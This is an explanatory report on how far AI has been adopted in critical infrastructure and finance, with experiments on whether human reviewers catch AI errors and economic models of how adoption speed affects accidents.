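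Regulators and utilities are still working out how to judge riskier uses of AI. In 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, launched SAFERai.power to build a shared framework for assessing AI before utilities use it in critical grid applications. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists more than 25 founding members, including NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and many large utilities. The members plan to describe how AI can fail at each level of autonomy and what evidence a supplier should provide. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, did not call for a ban but said the industry needs to understand the benefits and the risks.

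In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued a binding order telling NERC to propose mandatory standards for data centres by the end of the year. Data centres can change their demand almost instantly, which can destabilise the voltage on nearby lines. The order doesn't regulate AI in control rooms, but it addresses a risk that AI can pose as an electricity customer, even to a grid whose operators have never adopted it.

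### Nuclear plants

In November 2024 Pacific Gas & Electric announced that it was installing a generative AI tool called Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant in California. The tool runs on computers at the site and helps staff search and summarise technical documents. Staff use it for office work, although an engineer might act on a bad summary.

As noted earlier, the NRC found no general bar on AI in its regulations. Two rules that never mention AI would nevertheless make it hard to put a model in charge of a reactor:

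- An operator may change a plant without the NRC's prior approval only if the change passes a series of tests. It must not, for example, create the possibility of a kind of accident that the plant's safety analysis hasn't considered. The company would find that hard to show for a learned controller whose failures it can't list.
- Only a licensed operator may handle a reactor's controls. Any other equipment that affects its power level may be worked only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent.

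Under these rules, a company could apply for a licence amendment or an exemption, but it would bear the burden of proof. NRC cyber-security rules are a further obstacle, and plants commonly comply by using hardware that lets data flow out of the safety systems but not in.

In a joint paper published in September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators recommended judging each AI application by how much harm its failure could cause and how much autonomy it has. A document search tool scores low on both. Controlling a nuclear plant, like controlling an airliner, is a good example of a walled-off task, because AI is common in the offices but specific rules obstruct its use at the controls.

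### Water, railways and telecoms

Wessex Water, a company in the west of England, has used StormHarvester software to find blockages in sewers. The model learns what water level to expect in each sewer after a given amount of rain. When a sensor shows a higher level, staff get an alert and can send a crew before sewage causes flooding. The software has an advisory role in maintenance. The governing rule is the company's general duty under the Water Industry Act 1991 to keep its area effectively drained, which applies whichever software it uses.

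The United States regulates the computers of its drinking-water systems lightly. Since 2018, systems that serve more than 3,300 people have had to assess the risks to their electronic and automated equipment and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. In 2023 the agency tried to make states inspect the systems' cyber security, but withdrew the order after several states and water associations sued. If a small town wanted AI to run its pumps, its budget and old equipment would probably hold it back more than federal law would.

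The Metropolitan Transportation Authority attached Google smartphones to several New York subway carriages between September 2024 and January 2025. The phones recorded sound and vibration, and a model used the recordings to find places where the track might be damaged. The authority reported that the system found 92% of the defects its inspectors had located. Inspectors then confirmed the findings, so this system too gave advice about maintenance. The subway must follow a written safety plan under state supervision. Mainline railways have a more explicit rule that a person must inspect the track by eye at set intervals unless the Federal Railroad Administration grants a waiver.

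Some metros, including line 14 in Paris, have run without drivers for decades. They rely on conventional automation, so they are not evidence that AI controls trains.

Telecoms companies seem more willing to let AI act. In 2025 Vodafone and Ericsson reported a trial in London in which software, some of it based on machine learning, switched parts of 5G radio equipment into sleep mode when traffic was low. They said the equipment's daily power use fell by up to a third. The software acts on the network directly, which makes it supervised control, or autonomous control if no engineer is watching. British law requires network companies to reduce the risk of anything that would compromise their service, but it does not specify whether a person or a program should switch off a radio.

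The data centres behind telephone and internet services offer the best-documented move from advice to control. In 2016 Google used neural networks to recommend how its operators should run the cooling equipment. By 2018 it had given the software direct control at several sites:

1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
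3. The system chooses the combination that should use the least energy without breaking the safety limits.
4. A conventional control system at the site checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out.

Operators could take back control at any time. Google said that its engineers had grown tired of carrying out the recommendations by hand and that the automatic version cut cooling energy by about 30% on average. The figure is Google's own, and the company had reason to publicise a success. But the case shows that an operator can go from advisory use to supervised control in two years where no regulator prevents it and ordinary equipment can take over. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024, so the example is relevant to critical infrastructure as well as to ordinary business.

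AI already adjusts pumps and cooling equipment from sensor readings in a less heavily regulated industry. That work is comparable to reactor control, so the lack of a suitable product can't fully explain why reactor operators don't use AI for it. This strengthens the evidence that reactors are walled off.

### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects equipment or people. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent damage would count, while one that only forecasts how much water customers will use probably wouldn't. Software used only for cyber security doesn't count.

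The Act permits high-risk AI if suppliers and operators meet certain conditions. Suppliers have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. An operator that uses such a system has to keep its logs, assign competent people to supervise it, and report serious incidents, including lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

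None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the infrastructure uses and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. In July 2026 the EU postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Rail, aviation and motor vehicles mostly stay under their own safety laws.

The delay may have a lasting effect because the Act, as passed in 2024, largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless somebody later changes their design significantly. A water company that buys a model in 2027 might keep using it for years without the supplier having to meet the requirements. The exemption is narrower for public authorities, which own many European waterworks.

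### Finance, the hard case

Governments count finance as critical infrastructure because people can't buy food or receive wages if payments stop. Finance is also near the top of every ranking of AI adoption, so high stakes alone don't keep AI out of an industry.

The newest evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Part of the rise may be due to changes in who answered and what the survey covered, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The results describe the firms that responded, not the whole sector.

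Only 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. Four fifths used agents to support decisions, 46% let them carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% let them act with human approval for certain steps. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that started and carried out actions with little real-time human involvement.

The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that one in 50 uses of AI was fully autonomous in 2024. That figure is a share of uses and the newer 2% is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether full autonomy became more common over the two years. The newer figure also leaves out firms whose agents act within fixed rules, though many of those agents may act without anyone approving each step.

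Firms mostly used AI agents for office productivity and writing code. At 16% of firms, agents communicated with customers automatically. No more than 9% used them, or planned to within the next year, for trading, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

Older forms of AI have long controlled a core task in finance autonomously and on a vast scale. Card companies have used neural networks to detect fraud since the early 1990s. When a customer pays, the model scores the transaction for risk, and the bank's computer can decline it immediately, without human review. This practice spread because a person couldn't review each payment in time and because a mistake usually means the customer has to make a phone call. Finance therefore counts against the claim that sensitive sectors stay walled off, though it fits the narrower idea that firms at first keep new kinds of AI away from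 their most consequential decisions.

The firms seem to be holding the agents back mostly by choice. The FCA told Parliament in October 2026 that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Existing rules make senior managers personally responsible for their firms' systems, and The Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its rules on major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

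Most firms have written policies on AI, but only around half of the firms that gave detailed responses reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Firms also depend heavily on outside suppliers, whose products made up 39% of reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that three companies accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, and that only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a supplier. Ten respondents accounted for 62% of the highly material systems, so averages across firms are a poor guide to where most of the risk lies.

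AI adoption in finance looks broadly similar outside Britain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* finds that 81% of surveyed firms were adopting AI at some level. Of the industry respondents, 40% described their adoption as advanced, compared with 20% of regulators, which suggests that many regulators are learning the technology later than the firms they supervise.

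Financial firms also use AI for cyber defence. In September 2026, the FCA and the Bank of England published reviews of how firms use the most capable models to find weaknesses in their own systems. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms told the regulators that the value depended less on the model than on the tools and controls around it. The regulators added no new rules. A bank may reasonably let AI search its code for weaknesses but not approve loans.

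### Circuit breakers after the Flash Crash

Markets had already learned what fast software can do. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9%, most of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators traced the fall to an interaction between programs:

1. A fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It told the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price.
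2. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other.
3. This pushed up the volume, and the program responded by selling faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.
4. Prices fell, other traders withdrew, and some shares changed hands for a penny.

If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program's target would be to sell 900, and the target would double to 1,800 if they passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 20,000. The fund company had treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb its sales, but volume no longer showed that. In Arnold and Toner's terms, this resembles a failure of specification, though the program followed a fixed rule and was not AI. A London trader was later convicted of placing deceptive orders that day, so deliberate misuse may also have contributed.

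The futures market stopped the fall with an automatic five-second pause, after which buyers returned. Exchanges then cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

Regulators have since required two kinds of circuit breaker. The first sets a moving band around each share's average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The second kind stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in one day, and until the next day if it falls 20%. Exchanges had market-wide breakers before 2010, but their thresholds were too high for the Flash Crash to trigger them.

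Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that hold many different shares. In March 2020 the market-wide circuit breaker paused trading on four days, and the markets reopened without a repeat of the 2010 flash crash.

A market circuit breaker responds to the price, whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network placed the orders, so it works even if nobody understands the software. Google's local cooling controls work on the same principle, as do the relays that disconnect a power line when the current gets too high. Such protection lets an operator use AI that nobody can fully explain, as long as someone can define a dangerous result in advance and there is a safe way to stop.

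One reason finance can be both critical and quick to adopt AI may be that a market can close for 15 minutes and cancel bad trades, while a power grid can't pause because supply has to match demand every second. The grid's emergency systems protect the equipment by cutting off customers.

### Whether adoption is outrunning the safeguards

These deployments have been cautious, but Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that American infrastructure increasingly relies on AI for its core operations and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want operators to act now because fixing the problem later may be too expensive.

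In 2024 CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* described operators as seeking to integrate AI across their organisations. The Carnegie paper used stronger wording two years later, which fits the general rise in adoption but doesn't measure how many plants AI controls.

Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities gradually began to connect their systems to the internet. Engineers could then check a distant substation without driving to it. But the connections also exposed equipment that wasn't designed for a network outsiders could reach, and utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since.

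In December 2015, hackers entered three Ukrainian electricity companies through their office networks and used the companies' own remote-control systems to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Workers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

The comparison is persuasive about dependence. Many small conveniences, each apparently harmless, made it possible for strangers to reach utilities' circuit breakers, which no utility in 1995 had decided to allow. AI may spread the same way, through maintenance tools and devices with built-in models. The Ukrainian companies could recover because their workers still knew how to run the grid by hand, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills.

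The comparison with the internet is less persuasive about how quickly the danger will arrive. The internet exposed systems to attackers, who look for the weakest point. An AI accident can happen without an attacker, but then nobody is searching for the input that will cause it. Governments have also acted earlier on AI. Nine agencies published advice while most documented uses were still forecasting and maintenance, whereas utilities connected much of their equipment long before the grid had enforceable cyber-security standards.

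Pendleton and colleagues also contrast banks, where an AI failure might trigger an unneeded fraud alert, with utilities, where the failure of an AI-enabled control system might cut off power. This understates the risk in finance, where failures can be much more serious, as the Flash Crash demonstrated. The utility example also depends on AI being part of the control system, and there is little public evidence that AI is used in the central control rooms of grids and reactors.

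Surveys don't settle how widely operators have deployed AI. The British one has a known sample but covers only finance. Lee (2026) claims in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Robert Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Dragos research he cites is about hackers already inside industrial networks, which is a good reason to worry about plant security but doesn't show how many plants let AI run their equipment.

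The two views are easier to reconcile if "core operations" includes forecasting. Suppose a grid operator has used a model for years to predict wind power. Because the model is usually accurate, the operator has reduced the power stations it keeps in reserve from 4,000 megawatts to 2,000. Then an unusual storm leaves the wind farms 3,000 megawatts short of the forecast, and the operator has to cut off customers, even though the AI controlled no equipment and the operator followed every rule about human control.

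On this reading, Pendleton and colleagues are right that dependence on AI can grow faster than safeguards, even while control functions remain closed to AI. Most of the barriers described here, such as licensing for reactor operators and certification for grid controllers, restrict who may act on the equipment. Far fewer limit how much an operator may rely on a prediction, and forecasting is where grid companies have been adopting AI.

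## Experiments on whether human review catches AI errors

Most of the AI that armed forces, infrastructure operators and hospitals use for consequential work only gives advice. When a recommendation is wrong, the last safeguard against an accident is the judgement of the person who reads it. Experimenters can test that judgement directly because they know which recommendations are wrong.

A reviewer can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. A slower problem is loss of skill, where people who have worked with an aid do worse after losing it than they did before they had it.

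### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

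Doctors with the original recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, versus 76.1% for doctors with the flawed ones. The adjusted gap was 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 10 to 27). About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages seem to cover all six cases. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, the doctors still got about 62% of those right, although some of them had not looked at the bad advice. The trial compares bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI.

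In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that cites medical sources for its answers. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the system's answers and sources and let them revise their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and some of the difference may come from harder questions having more misleading sources.

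The 65% also overstates how well review works, because it leaves out questions that the physician had got wrong too. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply 44 more decisions in which both were initially wrong. None of these ended in a correct answer, and a reviewer can't be expected to catch a mistake they would have made alone. In total, the system gave 92 wrong answers, and the physicians ended up with the right one in 31 of those cases, about a third.

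Asking an AI to explain its output doesn't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

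A second opinion from other models has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot, and the traffic light will wrongly show green if all the models miss the same error.

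### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The experiments closest to military work use a simple task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong.

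People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change of answer, so the rates mix people who followed bad advice with people who followed good advice.

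*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in an earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

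This is encouraging for armies, but Kahn and colleagues admit that they can't prove training is the reason. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the civilians. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in the practice rounds, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The gap between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

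Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. They analysed about as many trials as one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the AI's advice.

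The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means an army that overstates how well it has tested a system will weaken its soldiers' review of it.

### Why a person and an AI together rarely beat the AI

In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right in 87.5% of the decisions (calculated from their counts), and the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. Using the AI made the physicians more accurate, but on average they would have improved more by copying its answers.

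In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a newer model and more realistic cases. They took real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, then asked other specialists to rate the possible actions for benefit and harm. For some of these cases, 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The doctors did better with AI than without it, but worse than the leading models did alone, partly because they often left out useful things the AI had suggested. Most of the AI systems' severe errors were also failures to recommend something the patient needed, which are harder to notice than a dangerous prescription.

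Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included the valuable AI suggestions they left out, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's. Nobody has observed this result, and the calculation assumes that doctors can tell which suggestions are valuable. But it suggests that the doctors' plans and the AI's each contained something useful that the other lacked.

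In an older pathology experiment, a pathologist and an AI together did beat either one alone. In 2016 Dayong Wang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a neural network to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Given one slide with cancer and one without, the network would rank the cancerous slide higher 92.5% of the time. A pathologist would do so 96.6% of the time, and the two combined 99.5%.

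The main difference was that a formula combined the answers. The pathologist and the network scored each slide separately, and he never saw its output, so he couldn't defer to it or dismiss it. They tended to make different mistakes, so each could compensate for the other's. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is not enough by itself. Chanda's physicians did that too, but they then had to decide which answer to trust, and they often decided wrongly.

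If AI alone keeps outscoring people who use AI, hospitals and armies will find it harder to justify paying human reviewers. But the scores measure average accuracy on test cases, which is a poor measure of how much a reviewer helps in the rare cases when they notice that the whole recommendation makes no sense.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence that experts lose skill. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at procedures done without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

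This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop in detection rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the doctors may have been busier, because the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that the fall was largest in centres that had started with high detection rates. This surprised the team, but chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because an unusually good three months is usually followed by a more ordinary three.

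In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI assistance, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Once adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was no better or worse than the first. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill.

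Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill disappears once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital could give up its AI without lasting harm to its doctors' skills. But an operator whose AI fails in the middle of a shift might still perform worse, because that operator, like the Polish doctors, would have been using AI regularly until then.

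### How many errors get through

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors miss 4, while those who catch 40% miss 12. A catch rate as low as 40% is plausible, since physicians in Chanda's study ended up with the right answer in only a third of the cases where the AI was wrong.

| Recommendations | Wrong | Share caught | Errors left |
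|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 40% | 120 |

If the volume rises tenfold and the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of missed errors rises from 4 to 120, even though the model is as accurate as before.

Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as volume grows, unless the organisation hires more of them. If volume grows tenfold, a team that used to spend three minutes on each recommendation has 18 seconds. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. The review attributes automation bias to how people divide their limited attention. If so, good intentions and training can only partly prevent it.

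A more accurate model can make human review worse, sometimes by enough that more errors get through. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a model's error rate from 2% to 1%, and reviewers become less careful and catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%. Of 1,000 recommendations, 10 are now wrong and 6 of those get through, compared with 4 before.

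Reviewers can also add errors. If they overrule 5% of the 980 correct recommendations and choose something worse each time, they introduce 49 errors, about three times the 16 that good reviewers remove. Telling people to be more suspicious of AI therefore isn't a complete solution.

### Control rooms and command posts

None of these experiments took place in a control room or a command post, and there are reasons to think that reviewers who work there could do either better or worse than the participants did.

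Infrastructure operators might do better than the doctors in these experiments because they can look for more evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases, where a doctor can't order another test. A grid controller can compare a recommendation with live voltage readings and call a colleague at the power station. People also tend to take more care when lives depend on it.

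Evidence from real clinics is mildly reassuring. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could hardly tell the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot from those of other doctors. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the trial doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

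The main reason to expect human review to work less well in practice is that errors are rarer outside the laboratory. In both trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong, so an alert doctor would soon have become suspicious. A controller might follow a good model for months before its first serious mistake, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, people are least likely to notice a mistake after a long run of good advice. The aircraft experiments also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they notice a danger when the machine gives no warning, which is much of a control-room operator's job.

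How well human review works in a command post depends heavily on whether the reviewer can check the AI's answer independently. The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. An analyst reviewing a suggested target may have only the same blurred video that the model used, and much less time than a doctor with a written case. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore better read as what trained people can do when the answer is clearly visible.

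People using older military automation have both trusted it when it was wrong and overridden it when it was right. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification, together with a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system.

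## How adoption speed changes the number and spread of accidents: economic models

If human reviewers miss some of an AI system's errors, the expected number of accidents is the accident rate multiplied by exposure, which is how many organisations use the system and for how long. Slower adoption reduces exposure, at least for a while. Its effect on the accident rate is harder to predict, because the rate depends on how people learn to make the system safer.

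### A thousand power plants

Imagine 1,000 power plants that could hand a task to an AI system. Either they all adopt it in the first year, or 100 adopt it each year for ten years. At first, each plant that uses the system has a 2% chance of an accident per year.

Over ten years, the fast path involves 10,000 plant-years of use and the slow path 5,500. If the accident rate never changed, the fast path would have 200 accidents and the slow path 110. But engineers usually fix some faults, so suppose the rate falls by 20% each calendar year, perhaps because researchers elsewhere keep improving the system. The fast path then has 20 accidents in the first year, 16 in the second and about 89 over the decade. The slow path has only about 34, because most plants adopt the system after it has become safer.

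Now suppose that engineers find faults only by running the system, so that the accident rate falls by 20% for every 1,000 plant-years of use. The fast path gains 1,000 plant-years every year, so its total is still 89 accidents. The slow path takes four years to gain its first 1,000 and has about 68 accidents in total. That is fewer than on the fast path, but the rate is higher, at 12.3 per 1,000 plant-years compared with 8.9.

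Alternatively, plants might not share what they learn, and each plant's accident rate might fall by 20% with every year of its own experience.

| What lowers the rate by 20% | Fast path, ten years | Slow path, ten years | Slow path, per 1,000 plant-years | Slow path, if the plants run indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 89 | 34 | 6.2 | 45 |
| 1,000 plant-years of use in the industry | 89 | 68 | 12.3 | 97 |
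| One year of use at the same plant | 89 | 64 | 11.7 | 100 |

If the plants run indefinitely and the accident rate keeps falling in the same way, the fast path has 100 accidents in every case. Slow adoption then permanently prevents more than half of the accidents if time makes the system safer, but mostly postpones them if only use makes it safer.

These totals leave out accidents at plants that haven't adopted AI yet. In Arnold and Toner's chemical-plant scenario, the company buys its control software because its operators have made a series of well-publicised errors. The slow path keeps the old method going for an extra 4,500 plant-years. If the old method causes accidents at 1.5% of plants a year, that adds about 68, and the slow path ends the decade with 101 accidents even in the most favourable case. In that case, delay stops reducing total accidents once the old method's accident rate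 reaches about 1.2%. Counting only AI accidents therefore makes delay look better than it is wherever people or older machines were already doing the job badly.

### Waiting to see whether there is a disaster

The best-known economic argument for slow adoption comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They ask how quickly a planner who cares about everybody's welfare would let an economy switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might turn out to be very harmful. Their model has four parts:

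1. **Belief.** The planner starts with a 20% belief that a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster is reassuring, so the belief falls to 13% after ten years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.
2. **Irreversibility.** When the disaster strikes, each sector that uses the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to go back to the old one.
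3. **Damages.** Sectors that use the technology after a disaster do harm worth between one and five times what they produce. The harm grows as the technology becomes more capable.
4. **Threshold.** At any time, the planner allows the technology only in sectors whose potential damages are below a threshold. The threshold rises as the planner becomes less worried and the new technology pulls further ahead of the old.

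When the technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner should adopt it in a sector if

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and d is its damages as a multiple of N. The belief is μ, the yearly chance of the disaster if one is coming is λ (5%), and the chance of getting stuck is η (50%). The discount rate is ρ (4%), and the old and new technologies grow at gₒ (2%) and gₙ. The left side is the sector's gain this year. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the old output the sector can no longer produce plus the damage it can no longer stop.

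In year 30, with the new technology growing at 2.6% a year, it produces about 1.20 for every 1 the old technology produces, a gain of 0.20. The chance that a disaster happens that year and the sector gets stuck is about 0.13%. If a sector's damages are twice its output, getting stuck would mean losing about 136. The expected loss is then 0.18, which is less than the gain, so the sector should adopt. If damages are three times output, the expected loss is 0.29, and the sector should wait.

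The percentages below are calculated from equation 7 of Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper (equation 8 in the published article), using the values they chose for their example. The last column assumes that firms care only about their own losses, which equal the square root of the damage to society. If society loses 4, the firm loses 2.

| Year | Best share of sectors, 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors, 3.8% growth | Share that firms would choose, 2.6% growth |
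|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% | 92% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the planner should adopt the technology more slowly if it improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong and nobody can remove it. Rapid growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

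The result depends on the assumption that damage grows with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant in an appendix to the working paper, faster growth leads to faster adoption. In the published article, they find the same for sectors where the technology would still be worth more than the harm it does. They defend their main assumption with the example of disinformation, which does more harm if a model writes better. The assumption also seems plausible for targeting software, but it is less convincing for a chemical plant, where the amount of chlorine on the site limits the harm however capable the control system is.

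The long delays also depend on the new technology being no better than the old one at the start. With the values above and 2.6% growth, no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. If it were 20% better from the start, the best share in year 20 would be about 30% instead of 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman say the right values are enormously uncertain, so the dates in the table are useful only for comparing cases.

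A disaster in this model means discovering that the technology does harm, through causes such as disinformation, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyber attacks. The harm then continues for ever in sectors that cannot stop using it. Most accidents at a single plant end, and engineers repair the plant, so the model is more relevant to a dangerous flaw in a system that an entire industry can no longer do without.

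### When the wrong sectors go first

Firms adopt too early in this model because they ignore part of the harm to others. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a power company's failures might cost society four times the company's output but cost the company only 1.2 times its output. A retailer's failures might cost 1.5 times its output, all of which the retailer bears. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, the power company adopts it in about year 21 and the retailer in about year 25. Society would be best off if the retailer still adopted it then but the power company waited until about year 40.

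A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected harm that its firms ignore. The government would need detailed knowledge of each sector's potential damages. A single rate would delay adoption by both companies, but the power company would still adopt first.

Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", a term regulators more often use for a scheme in which firms test products under supervision. In their version, the government lets sectors below a certain level of potential damage adopt the technology whenever they like, and bars the others until a fixed date. If the government set the level at three times output and the date at year 40, the retailer could adopt in year 25, but the power company would have to wait. Setting the level too low or the date too late would deprive safe users of the benefits.

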